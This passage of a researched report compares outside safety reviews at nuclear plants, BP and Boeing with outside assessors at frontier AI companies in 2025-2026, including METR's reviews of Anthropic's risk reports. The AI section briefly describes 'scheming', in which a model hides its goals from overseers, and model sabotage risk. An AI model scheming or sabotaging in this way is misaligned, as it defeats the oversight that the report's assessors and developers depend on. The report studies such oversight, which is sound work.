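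These patterns fit what INPO was trying to do, but they fit the NRC's work equally well. After 1979 the NRC inspected plants more often, required better training and demanded more detailed reports of faults. In the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. David and colleagues say they can't determine how much of the improvement came from these efforts, though in their summary they say the NRC led the safety reforms. Every nuclear utility had joined INPO by the end of 1980, so researchers can't compare its members with American plants outside it.

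Researchers have measured other causes more successfully. From 1988 the NRC required plants to analyse systematically how an accident could happen, and most did so by estimating the probability and consequences of each possible failure. Plants adopted this method at different times. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Blanco, Caro and Corbett studied more than 25,000 reports of safety-related events from 1985 to 1998, and found that the number of events per month dropped by 12% after a plant adopted the method. Most of the drop came from fewer repeats of the same kind of failure. INPO was reviewing plants before and after they adopted the method, so its reviews are unlikely to explain the whole drop.

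Changes of ownership are another possible explanation for the improvement in safety. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales and found that safety improved at those that were sold. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (Lei and Tsai, 2019) corrected problems in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller and less significant effect. These sales came too late to explain the gains of the 1980s. Stronger financial incentives may have helped earlier, because some states began to reward owners for keeping their plants running. In 1988, for instance, California fixed a price for power from the Diablo Canyon plant that was far above the cost of running it.

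The reactors were also getting older, and worn equipment should have made them less reliable. Their age makes the improvement more impressive, but it also means the gains may not last. Taylor and Wolak warn that an owner of an ageing plant may be tempted to keep it running through a safety problem when electricity prices are high. At times in 2011, power in Texas sold for $3,000 per megawatt-hour, while a nuclear plant's cost of producing it is about $15.

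INPO probably contributed to the improvement, since it put pressure on badly run plants and those plants improved most. Nobody has shown how much it contributed. A researcher could make some progress by checking whether plants improved faster after a low grade than similar plants did after a slightly higher one, but INPO doesn't publish its grades.

### Davis-Besse

On 7 March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor vessel's lid, which was made of carbon steel six inches thick. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through the steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted, according to GAO's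 *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's audit office.

While the acid was eating through the lid, the NRC consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a "good performer", and so carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Its inspectors at the plant knew about acid deposits on the lid and air monitors clogged with acid, but didn't recognise how serious these signs were and didn't fully report them to colleagues who might have.

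The NRC also had a chance to find the hole sooner. After another plant discovered cracked tubes, the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect theirs by the end of 2001 or show why they could wait. FirstEnergy asked to wait until its next refuelling stop, at the end of March 2002. The NRC drafted an order to shut the plant down but then agreed to let it run until an inspection in mid-February. GAO found that the NRC had underestimated the risk of waiting, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

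INPO keeps its grades secret, so the public doesn't know how it rated Davis-Besse before 2002. If its teams visited every two years, at least one was probably there while the lid was corroding. Either the reviewers missed the problem, or they gave a warning that FirstEnergy didn't act on. Both possibilities count against the idea that peer review reliably catches a plant in decline, but the first would suggest that INPO needed better reviewers, and the second that it needed more power.

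The NRC's own task force blamed the NRC, FirstEnergy and the whole industry for failing to follow up on the lessons of earlier incidents, according to the NRC's *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*. American plants had by then been through more than 20 years of peer review, and INPO's duties include collecting such lessons and passing them on. INPO's confidential report on Davis-Besse, leaked to the *New York Times* that November, blamed the damage on putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might be doing the same, according to Schaefer's *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (2002).

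The incident changed how the industry examined its culture. In January 2002, weeks before workers found the hole, the NRC's survey of research had concluded that the role of regulators in fostering a strong safety culture "remains unclear". INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) set out eight principles and called for plants to assess their safety culture periodically. Under these principles, staff should be able to raise concerns without fear of retribution, and leaders should recognise that production goals can send mixed signals about safety. The document also warns against relying on a narrow set of performance figures. Such figures had looked good at many plants, where unplanned shutdowns had fallen.

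The NRC moved more slowly. In 2004 it disagreed with a GAO recommendation that it find better ways to spot declining safety early. In an MIT thesis, *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*, Alexander (2004) explains that regulators hesitated because their job was to check that plants met safety requirements, and judging a plant's culture could mean interfering with how managers ran it. The NRC later gave culture more weight in its oversight of reactors, and INPO lets the NRC see the results of INPO's culture reviews. By 2009 the NRC was satisfied that FirstEnergy had corrected the organisational problems behind the Davis-Besse incident. But the NRC had earlier called FirstEnergy a good performer, and its 2009 judgment doesn't show whether the new assessments would catch similar problems in time.

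### Candour and secrecy

INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry, to shame the worst plants. Rees read dozens of these reports and found them so tactful that he thought the reviewers were "pulling their punches". The chief executives who controlled INPO were nervous about having their plants' faults set out in writing, so INPO began sending each report only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a retired admiral who later ran INPO, counts confidentiality among the reasons for its success. He told the Deepwater Horizon commission that confidentiality had led to more open discussion of problems.

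International reviews offer some support for this view. Wahlström and colleagues observe that governments often publish the results of reviews by the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that the reports tend to be "quite diplomatic" as a result. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, so its teams can be franker. Nobody has tested this by giving the same plant both a public and a private review, so it remains an informed impression. But the early INPO reports were too polite even when only people in the industry could read them, so publishing them in full would probably have made them blander.

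Campaigners led by Ralph Nader spent nine years in court trying to obtain INPO's reports, and lost in 1993. Other critics were closer to the industry. In 1985 utilities commissioned a review of INPO from some of their own leaders, who recommended naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. In 1992 a National Research Council committee also wanted the industry to name plants that did badly year after year and to threaten them with losing their insurance.

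These critics have a strong case. David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, and his co-authors point out that the public can't tell how serious the problems in INPO's reports are or whether anyone has fixed them. The NRC may read the reports, but it doesn't review them in detail. A person living near a plant therefore has to trust INPO, whose board consists of the companies it reviews, or the NRC, which was wrong about Davis-Besse. NIRS's *Davis-Besse* records that one campaign group told the NRC its failure there had eroded public trust, though the group presented this as common knowledge, not as a survey result.

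Confidential reviews can't do much to build public trust, however good they are. Wahlström and colleagues argue that a peer review could reassure the public only if people trusted the organisation behind it, understood how it worked and could learn what it found and how the plant responded. They also worry that trying to reassure the public would distract from a review's main purpose of helping the plant improve. In the election audit experiments, publication did the most to raise voters' confidence.

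The National Research Council suggests that a plant could publish a summary and keep the detailed report private. Interviews and observations would stay confidential, so staff could still speak frankly. Stoneturn Consultants would leave publication to the plants' owners, and cites the Columbia plant in Washington State, whose low rating became public in 2010. But owners with bad results have good reason not to publish voluntarily, and compulsory publication would give them more reason to lobby INPO for a better grade. Assessors of AI companies face a similar choice when they agree to redact their reports.

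INPO could also publish grades after a delay of perhaps ten years. By then many of the managers would have moved on, so the grades would embarrass fewer people and owners would have less reason to fight over them. Researchers could check whether INPO had given low grades to the plants that later had serious problems, which would give the public some evidence of whether to trust INPO's judgment. The grades would be too old to help anyone decide whether to trust a plant today.

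## Outside reviews of safety culture at BP and Boeing

Unlike INPO, two panels that reviewed safety culture outside the nuclear industry published their findings. One reported in 2007 on the oil company BP's American refineries, and the other in 2024 on the aircraft maker Boeing. Both panels followed accidents that killed many people and asked employees directly about safety culture.

### The explosion at Texas City

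On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that makes ingredients for gasoline. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the tower held 158 feet of liquid, but a faulty gauge showed about 8 feet, and a separate alarm had failed to sound. The liquid overflowed, burst out of a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the vent equipment. It injured another 180 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

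Managers knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty. The operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The Board also blamed BP's senior executives for years of cost-cutting. The executives had demanded another 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager persuaded them to restore less than half of it.

In late 2004 a consultancy, the Telos Group, surveyed 1,080 employees at the refinery and interviewed 112. In January 2005 it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about major accidents. The refinery's leaders accepted the findings and presented them to senior BP executives in February. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager summarised them for supervisors and added that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".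 BP's executives had considered stepping in but decided not to, because injury rates had improved.

Two months was long enough to move some trailers, though not to replace worn-out equipment. But BP had received similar warnings earlier. A company audit in 2003 found the refinery in poor condition, and the site's leader was disappointed because "many things have shown up before".

### How the Baker panel gathered its evidence

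In August 2005 the Board urged BP to commission an independent panel. BP agreed, and its chief executive appointed 11 members, including a union official, several safety engineers and the head of the American nuclear industry's trade association. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, chaired it. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, examined safety culture, safety systems and head-office oversight at BP's five American refineries. Under its charter, the panel was not to assign blame for the explosion.

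BP chose the panel's members and paid for its work, much as companies pay their own auditors. But BP could not dismiss a member, and could only suggest factual corrections to the report. The panel also had less reason to please BP than an auditor who hopes to return every year, because it was doing a single, highly public job. Carolyn Merritt, who led the Chemical Safety Board, called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible" in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*.

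The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people. Hourly workers spoke without BP lawyers or union representatives present, and the interviewers offered them anonymity and made no transcripts. BP's lawyers attended the interviews with senior managers, which gave the managers more reason to be careful, though the panel thought both groups were candid.

In May 2006 the panel also ran an anonymous survey, similar in form to the hospital questionnaires but focused on preventing fires, explosions and leaks. Of 10,298 employees and contractors, 7,451 (72%) responded to its 65 statements. The table shows the percentage of each of four groups that disagreed that their refinery's culture encouraged people to raise concerns about these hazards.

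| Group | Carson | Cherry Point | Texas City | Toledo | Whiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 8% | 1% | 23% | 30% | 9% |
| Maintenance workers | 15% | 2% | 23% | 38%* | 9% |
| Full-time health and safety staff | 3% | 4% | 29% | 16%* | 13% |
| Operations managers | 0% | 5% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

*Fewer than 25 people.

At Texas City, health and safety staff were about four times as likely as operations managers to disagree. A head office that asked only managers would have missed most of the problem. The refineries also differed so much that a company-wide average would have meant little. Carson and Cherry Point, which had the best relations between workers and managers, had largely developed their cultures before BP bought them.

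Nobody had used this questionnaire before, so the panel couldn't compare BP with other oil companies or with BP before the explosion. The panel decided for itself that a negative response from about 20% of a group deserved attention. The survey was good at showing where BP had problems but couldn't show whether the culture was improving.

The panel's engineers also inspected equipment and found a danger that the survey could not have revealed, because even employees who feel safe speaking up can't report a hazard they don't recognise. At Whiting, thin metal discs shielded the valves that relieve excess pressure in a processing unit. Most of the discs had failed, and the pressure trapped behind them could have stopped the valves from working properly. Operators had recorded the abnormal readings for two years but had stopped requesting repairs, and nobody in charge understood the danger.

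The refinery removed the discs within two days of hearing about the problem. BP's own investigation then proposed changes that mostly concerned the discs. The panel's engineers objected that these changes would do little about the poor training and weak supervision that had let the fault persist. An outside reviewer can get a company to fix one fault much more easily than it can change the habits that caused it.

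### Personal safety and process safety

The panel's main finding was that BP had confused personal safety with process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as falls and car crashes, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many people at once. BP's injury rates were better than the industry average and improving, and its executives took this as evidence that the refineries were also controlling the risk of a major accident. But rules about helmets and ladders don't stop pipes from corroding, so a refinery can have a low injury rate and still be at risk of an explosion.

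BP had sensible reasons to care about personal safety, since driving accounted for 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors in 2003 and the government required it to report injuries. But BP also based pay on personal safety figures, and the panel saw no process safety target in any manager's performance contract from before 2006. At Texas City, the share of process safety tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had dropped after BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

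The Baker panel suggested a new measure that counts fires, explosions, large chemical releases and the injuries they cause, with each death counted as ten. Dividing the total by the hours worked, then multiplying by 200,000, gives a yearly rate per 100 full-time workers. In the panel's example, employees at a plant work 800,000 hours in a year with ten fires, three injuries, one death and nine releases:

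(10 + 3 + 10 + 9) / 800,000 × 200,000 = 8

This rate counts small fires even if they hurt nobody, so it can rise before anyone dies. But it depends on staff reporting those fires. The panel wanted BP to link pay to process safety, which would give staff a reason not to report them. The panel itself had warned that bonuses for low injury rates could discourage reporting.

### Who had to act at BP

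The panel made ten recommendations but had no power to enforce them, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board can't fine companies. BP's own directors were responsible for acting on the panel's recommendations. The panel recommended that they hire an independent monitor for at least five years and publish the monitor's annual reports to them on BP's progress. The Chemical Safety Board also called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety.

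In 2007 BP chose L. Duane Wilson, a retired oil executive who had served on the panel, as its monitor. He knew refineries and understood what the panel wanted. He could tell the directors that BP was falling behind, but he could not make it catch up.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety, fined BP $21 million after the explosion, and BP agreed to correct hazards at Texas City. In October 2009 OSHA proposed a further $87 million in penalties, mostly because it found that BP had not done all the work it had promised. BP disputed this but agreed the following year to pay about $50 million. Government inspectors were still finding serious hazards at Texas City in late 2009, after a public inquiry into its culture and more than two years of independent monitoring.

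### What Deepwater Horizon adds

On 20 April 2010 BP lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil leaked into the sea for 87 days. This was little more than three years after the Baker panel reported, but the timing alone does not show that the panel's work had failed.

But the panel had examined only five refineries, not offshore drilling, which has different hazards and managers. Another company, Transocean, owned the rig and employed most of its crew. The disaster therefore can't show whether BP's refineries had become safer or whether their workers felt freer to raise concerns. OSHA's findings at Texas City are much better evidence of that.

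The disaster does suggest that reviewing one division may not reform the whole company. The panel addressed its advice to BP's directors and chief executive, who were also responsible for drilling, and it urged other companies to apply the lessons to their own operations. BP could have applied those lessons to its offshore business too. On the day of the explosion, managers from BP and Transocean were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work. That record did not measure the condition of the well, just as low injury rates at Texas City had not measured the condition of the tower.

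Brundage and colleagues would call judging all of BP by its refineries an abstraction error. To avoid this error, a reviewer needs to examine each dangerous part of a company or say clearly which parts the review left out.

### Boeing employees who work for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States, but the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking. Congress has allowed such delegation since the 1920s, and the FAA has delegated work to Boeing as an organisation since 2009, according to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*. More than 1,000 Boeing employees now approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

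The law requires Boeing employees who work for the FAA to act independently of Boeing while doing so, but Boeing still pays and promotes them. Their careers depend on one company, while an outside auditor can find another client. The advantage for the FAA is that these employees know the aircraft well and see problems early, which is also an argument for placing auditors inside AI companies.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it relied on one sensor at a time. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

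The FAA had delegated much of the work of approving the 737 MAX to Boeing. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know about the change. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not reported them. In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39% of respondents in this role said they perceived undue pressure.

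Delegation wasn't the only cause. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Even if the FAA had done all the checking itself, it would have relied on Boeing for information about the aircraft.

### The expert panel on Boeing

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review as part of a law reforming how the FAA certifies aircraft (Koenig, 2024). The FAA chose the panel, which began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. Several members worked for the FAA, including the manager of its office for certifying Boeing aircraft. The panel was therefore independent of Boeing but not of the FAA, whose performance it also had to assess.

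The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held more than 250 interviews with employees of Boeing and the FAA, each lasting at least an hour. It also studied seven surveys by Boeing and two of its unions, but didn't run one of its own. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews.

The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Since the crashes, Boeing had set up a safety committee of directors, appointed a chief safety officer, introduced yearly safety training and opened an online portal called Speak Up for confidential reports. Yet many employees didn't know what the safety culture programme was for or how it worked. Most were not comfortable with terms such as "just culture", in which people can admit honest mistakes without punishment. Boeing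 also kept changing its procedures. It had rewritten its main safety manual and described the changes only as a "Major Rewrite".

The panel's evidence about reporting matters more than its evidence about whether employees knew the vocabulary, because a mechanic who has never heard of just culture may still report every loose bolt. Employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. But the panel couldn't confirm that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. The manager who investigated a concern might also decide the pay of the person who had raised it.

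Boeing had moved the employees who act for the FAA out of the design teams' chain of command. The FAA panel thought this reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but it found that Boeing could still punish these employees through their pay or layoff ranking. Some of these employees said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. Boeing gave the panel no figures to show whether its reforms were working. FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the specialists on both sides without consulting them.

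Product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonuses for 2022, which suggests that Boeing's leaders gave safety little weight. In August 2023 Boeing also changed the wording of its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation", though this probably mattered less than the bonuses.

The Boeing panel didn't publish percentages like those in the Baker panel's survey. Its findings show that some employees feared retaliation, but not how many or whether the fear was worse in some factories than others. Without such figures, a later review can't measure how much has changed. The panel recommended that Boeing assess its culture regularly with help from outside specialists.

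### The door plug and the production audit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, which covers an unused exit, blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Everyone survived. Federal investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug during repairs and put it back without four bolts that should have held it in place. AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024) notes that the expert panel's review was already under way. The panel had not yet reported, so the accident doesn't show whether its advice worked. But it does suggest that the programmes Boeing had started after the crashes were not yet preventing basic mistakes in its factory.

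The FAA responded with a six-week audit of 737 MAX production, which checked whether workers followed the approved procedures. According to the *New York Times*, Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, failed seven of 13. At Spirit, auditors saw mechanics use a hotel key card to check a door seal.

An audit like this finds faults that a company can start correcting the next day, but it doesn't explain why workers ignored or misunderstood the procedures. The expert panel's interviews suggested reasons, such as confusing documents and reluctance to report problems, but the panel could not connect them to any particular fault. An overseer needs both kinds of evidence to learn what is going wrong in a factory and why.

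### Who had to act at Boeing

The expert panel gave Boeing six months to write a plan for carrying out the recommendations and asked the FAA to form a team to check its progress. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, as it announced in *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA said it was tracking the completion of each one, so it was checking its own work on nine of them.

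The FAA had far more power over Boeing than the Baker panel's monitor had over BP. After the door plug accident, it barred Boeing from building more than 38 of its 737 MAX aircraft a month without permission. The FAA also decided how much of its own work to delegate to Boeing. It stopped the company from issuing the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for individual 787s in 2022.

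The FAA relaxed both restrictions in the autumn of 2025. It let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors, and allowed production of the 737 MAX to rise to 42 a month. These decisions suggest the FAA thought Boeing was building aircraft more carefully. They are weaker evidence about its safety culture, since production quality can improve under close supervision while staff remain afraid to speak up.

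In September 2025 the FAA also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee acting for the FAA had found that a 737 MAX didn't meet the standards, and a colleague pressed them to approve it anyway so that Boeing could deliver it on time. This suggests that the interviewees who worried about interference had good reason to. It doesn't show that the reforms failed, because the alleged pressure came before Boeing could have acted on the expert panel's report.

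A list of completed recommendations can show that Boeing has rewritten a procedure or explained Speak Up more clearly, but not that employees now trust it. Finding that out requires asking them again. The Baker panel told BP to run another anonymous culture survey about a year after the panel's report, using the panel's own survey as a baseline. Boeing also has a baseline, the 39% who perceived undue pressure in 2016. The FAA could have an outside organisation ask the same question every year and publish the answers.

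## Outside assessors at AI companies in 2025 and 2026

The panels at BP and Boeing began work after fatal disasters, but frontier AI developers have let in outside assessors without waiting for one. In 2025 these assessors mostly tested models or read documents for a limited time, but by October 2026 a small team was working inside Anthropic with access close to an employee's. Little of this work meets the strict definition of an audit, because assessors have no agreed standard to judge a developer against and the developer usually decides what they see.

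### Who assesses the developers, and on what terms

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has the longest public record of any outside assessor at Anthropic. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research specialises in detecting "scheming", in which a model pursues a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are publicly funded and test models for their governments.

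The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, describes three roles for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). They can confirm a developer's own work, for instance by rerunning its tests or examining whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to make a biological weapon. They can apply their own methods, such as attacking a model's safeguards. They can also supply expertise the developer lacks and help design its tests, which is closer to consulting than to auditing.

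The Forum leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the assessments go, and says they should give assessors "only the minimum information necessary". The developer's own staff can do some of the open-ended testing if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. The Forum acknowledges that few organisations can do the work, that they follow no common technical standard, and that nobody has settled how to fund them. It also notes that document reviews show how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works under stress.

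METR deals with the funding problem by taking no fee. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no money for its longest assessment of the company. That removes the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors. Yet METR can see inside a company only with the company's permission, and a developer that disliked one report could decline to invite METR back. Wanting to keep its access might influence an unpaid assessor the way wanting to keep a client influences a paid one.

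The terms also vary from one assessment to the next. The table compares three that METR published on Anthropic within about two months.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Whether a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could do AI research | Mainly Anthropic's answers and test scores, plus ten business days with the model | Could review and edit METR's summary, which METR then approved |
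| 20 October | Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting against its wishes | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| 5 November | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research | Eleven weeks at the company, internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR found most useful |

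The September assessment shows why access to a model is no longer enough for outside assessors. METR (2026) ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. In June, METR (2026) had tested an earlier model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. An assessor that runs out of hard enough tasks has to rely on the developer's own data, and then needs a way to check it.

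The October review was the most restricted of the three. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They report that they made minor changes after Anthropic commented but did not alter their conclusions. They also disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review. An assessor who knows the company can block a review has a reason to soften it in advance, even if the company never uses its veto.

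The public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 also had gaps. METR, which conducted it, withheld longer extracts from the model's reasoning and part of the checklist behind its conclusions, among other details. Sato, who works at METR, maintains that none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

### METR's early reviews of Anthropic

METR began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with a pilot. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have stood up to a developer that tried to game the review.

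METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in March. Its next review, in May, was much more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. METR agreed only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

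Much of Anthropic's case rested on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's larger objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research and overlooked the danger that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could replace researchers.

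If METR had given only a pass or fail, it would presumably have passed the report, since it agreed that the risk was very low. Readers would not have learned that Anthropic had reached the right answer with a weak argument. That matters because Anthropic might use the same argument again for a more dangerous model.

METR prepared an *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. It also recommended that Anthropic publish more "leading indicators", which are early signs of faster progress. Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, discussed leading indicators. This sequence suggests that an assessor's advice can affect what a developer discloses, though Anthropic may have planned to include the indicators anyway.

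### The dispute over the August 2026 report

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can reach it in two ways. One is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to double the baseline pace of progress. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend looks likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The threshold applies as soon as Anthropic observes or expects such a doubling.

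Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

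Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader who hears "less than two" might imagine 1.3 or 1.5 and would not guess that the company was within 2% of its own threshold by that measure. Gujarat's auditors similarly took advantage of a threshold when they recorded pollution readings just under the legal limit. But they made up many of their readings, while METR and Anthropic disagreed only about how to describe the figure.

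METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. It considered it "plausible" that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

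The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the index rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = recent rise per year / earlier rise per year

METR estimated that the rate of improvement in the scores of Anthropic's models had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An increase from 10 points a year to 19, for example, would be an acceleration of 1.9. Other reasonable analyses gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less specialised in benchmarks than those of its rivals.

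The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had passed two. The cause of the acceleration is even less certain. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of it, and thought that other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up.

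METR may have had better evidence than it published. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word that the missing evidence supports its conclusions. METR says that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

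The assessment was nevertheless far deeper than a model test. Its length and interviews bring it closer to the second AI Assurance Level than to the first, though it covered only one question and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models. It also reached the general public through an Associated Press story, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

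### Whether the review changed Anthropic's position

On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It did so in an amended prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic publishes its risk report, which puts the acceleration below two |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR staff work at Anthropic |
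| 26 October | Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review and its own estimate |
| 9 November | Anthropic writes that its new model, Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
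| 10 November | Anthropic announces that it has met the threshold |

Zinner points out that the statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible, because Anthropic can expect its research to speed up enough to meet the threshold even if Mythos 5.2 does not meet it alone.

METR may have pushed Anthropic into revising the prospectus on 2 November, though the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic must have read METR's text before 5 November to redact it, so it may have known METR's conclusions when it made the revision. METR also put some public pressure on the company. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

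But Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current ones. METR's main public estimate concerned progress that had already happened. Anthropic had also warned three days before METR published that it was close to the threshold, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress, partly because AI was speeding up AI research.

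METR's review may have influenced the change, but the order of events doesn't show that it did. METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same data, so each could have reached its conclusion independently. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and companies that mislead investors in a prospectus risk lawsuits, so its lawyers had a reason to prefer an early announcement. Stronger evidence would be an internal document from October or November in which Anthropic's staff discuss METR's findings as a reason to act.

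Outsiders can't check the new decision as well as the old one, because it depends on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions included forecasts for future models. Anthropic has not said which models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

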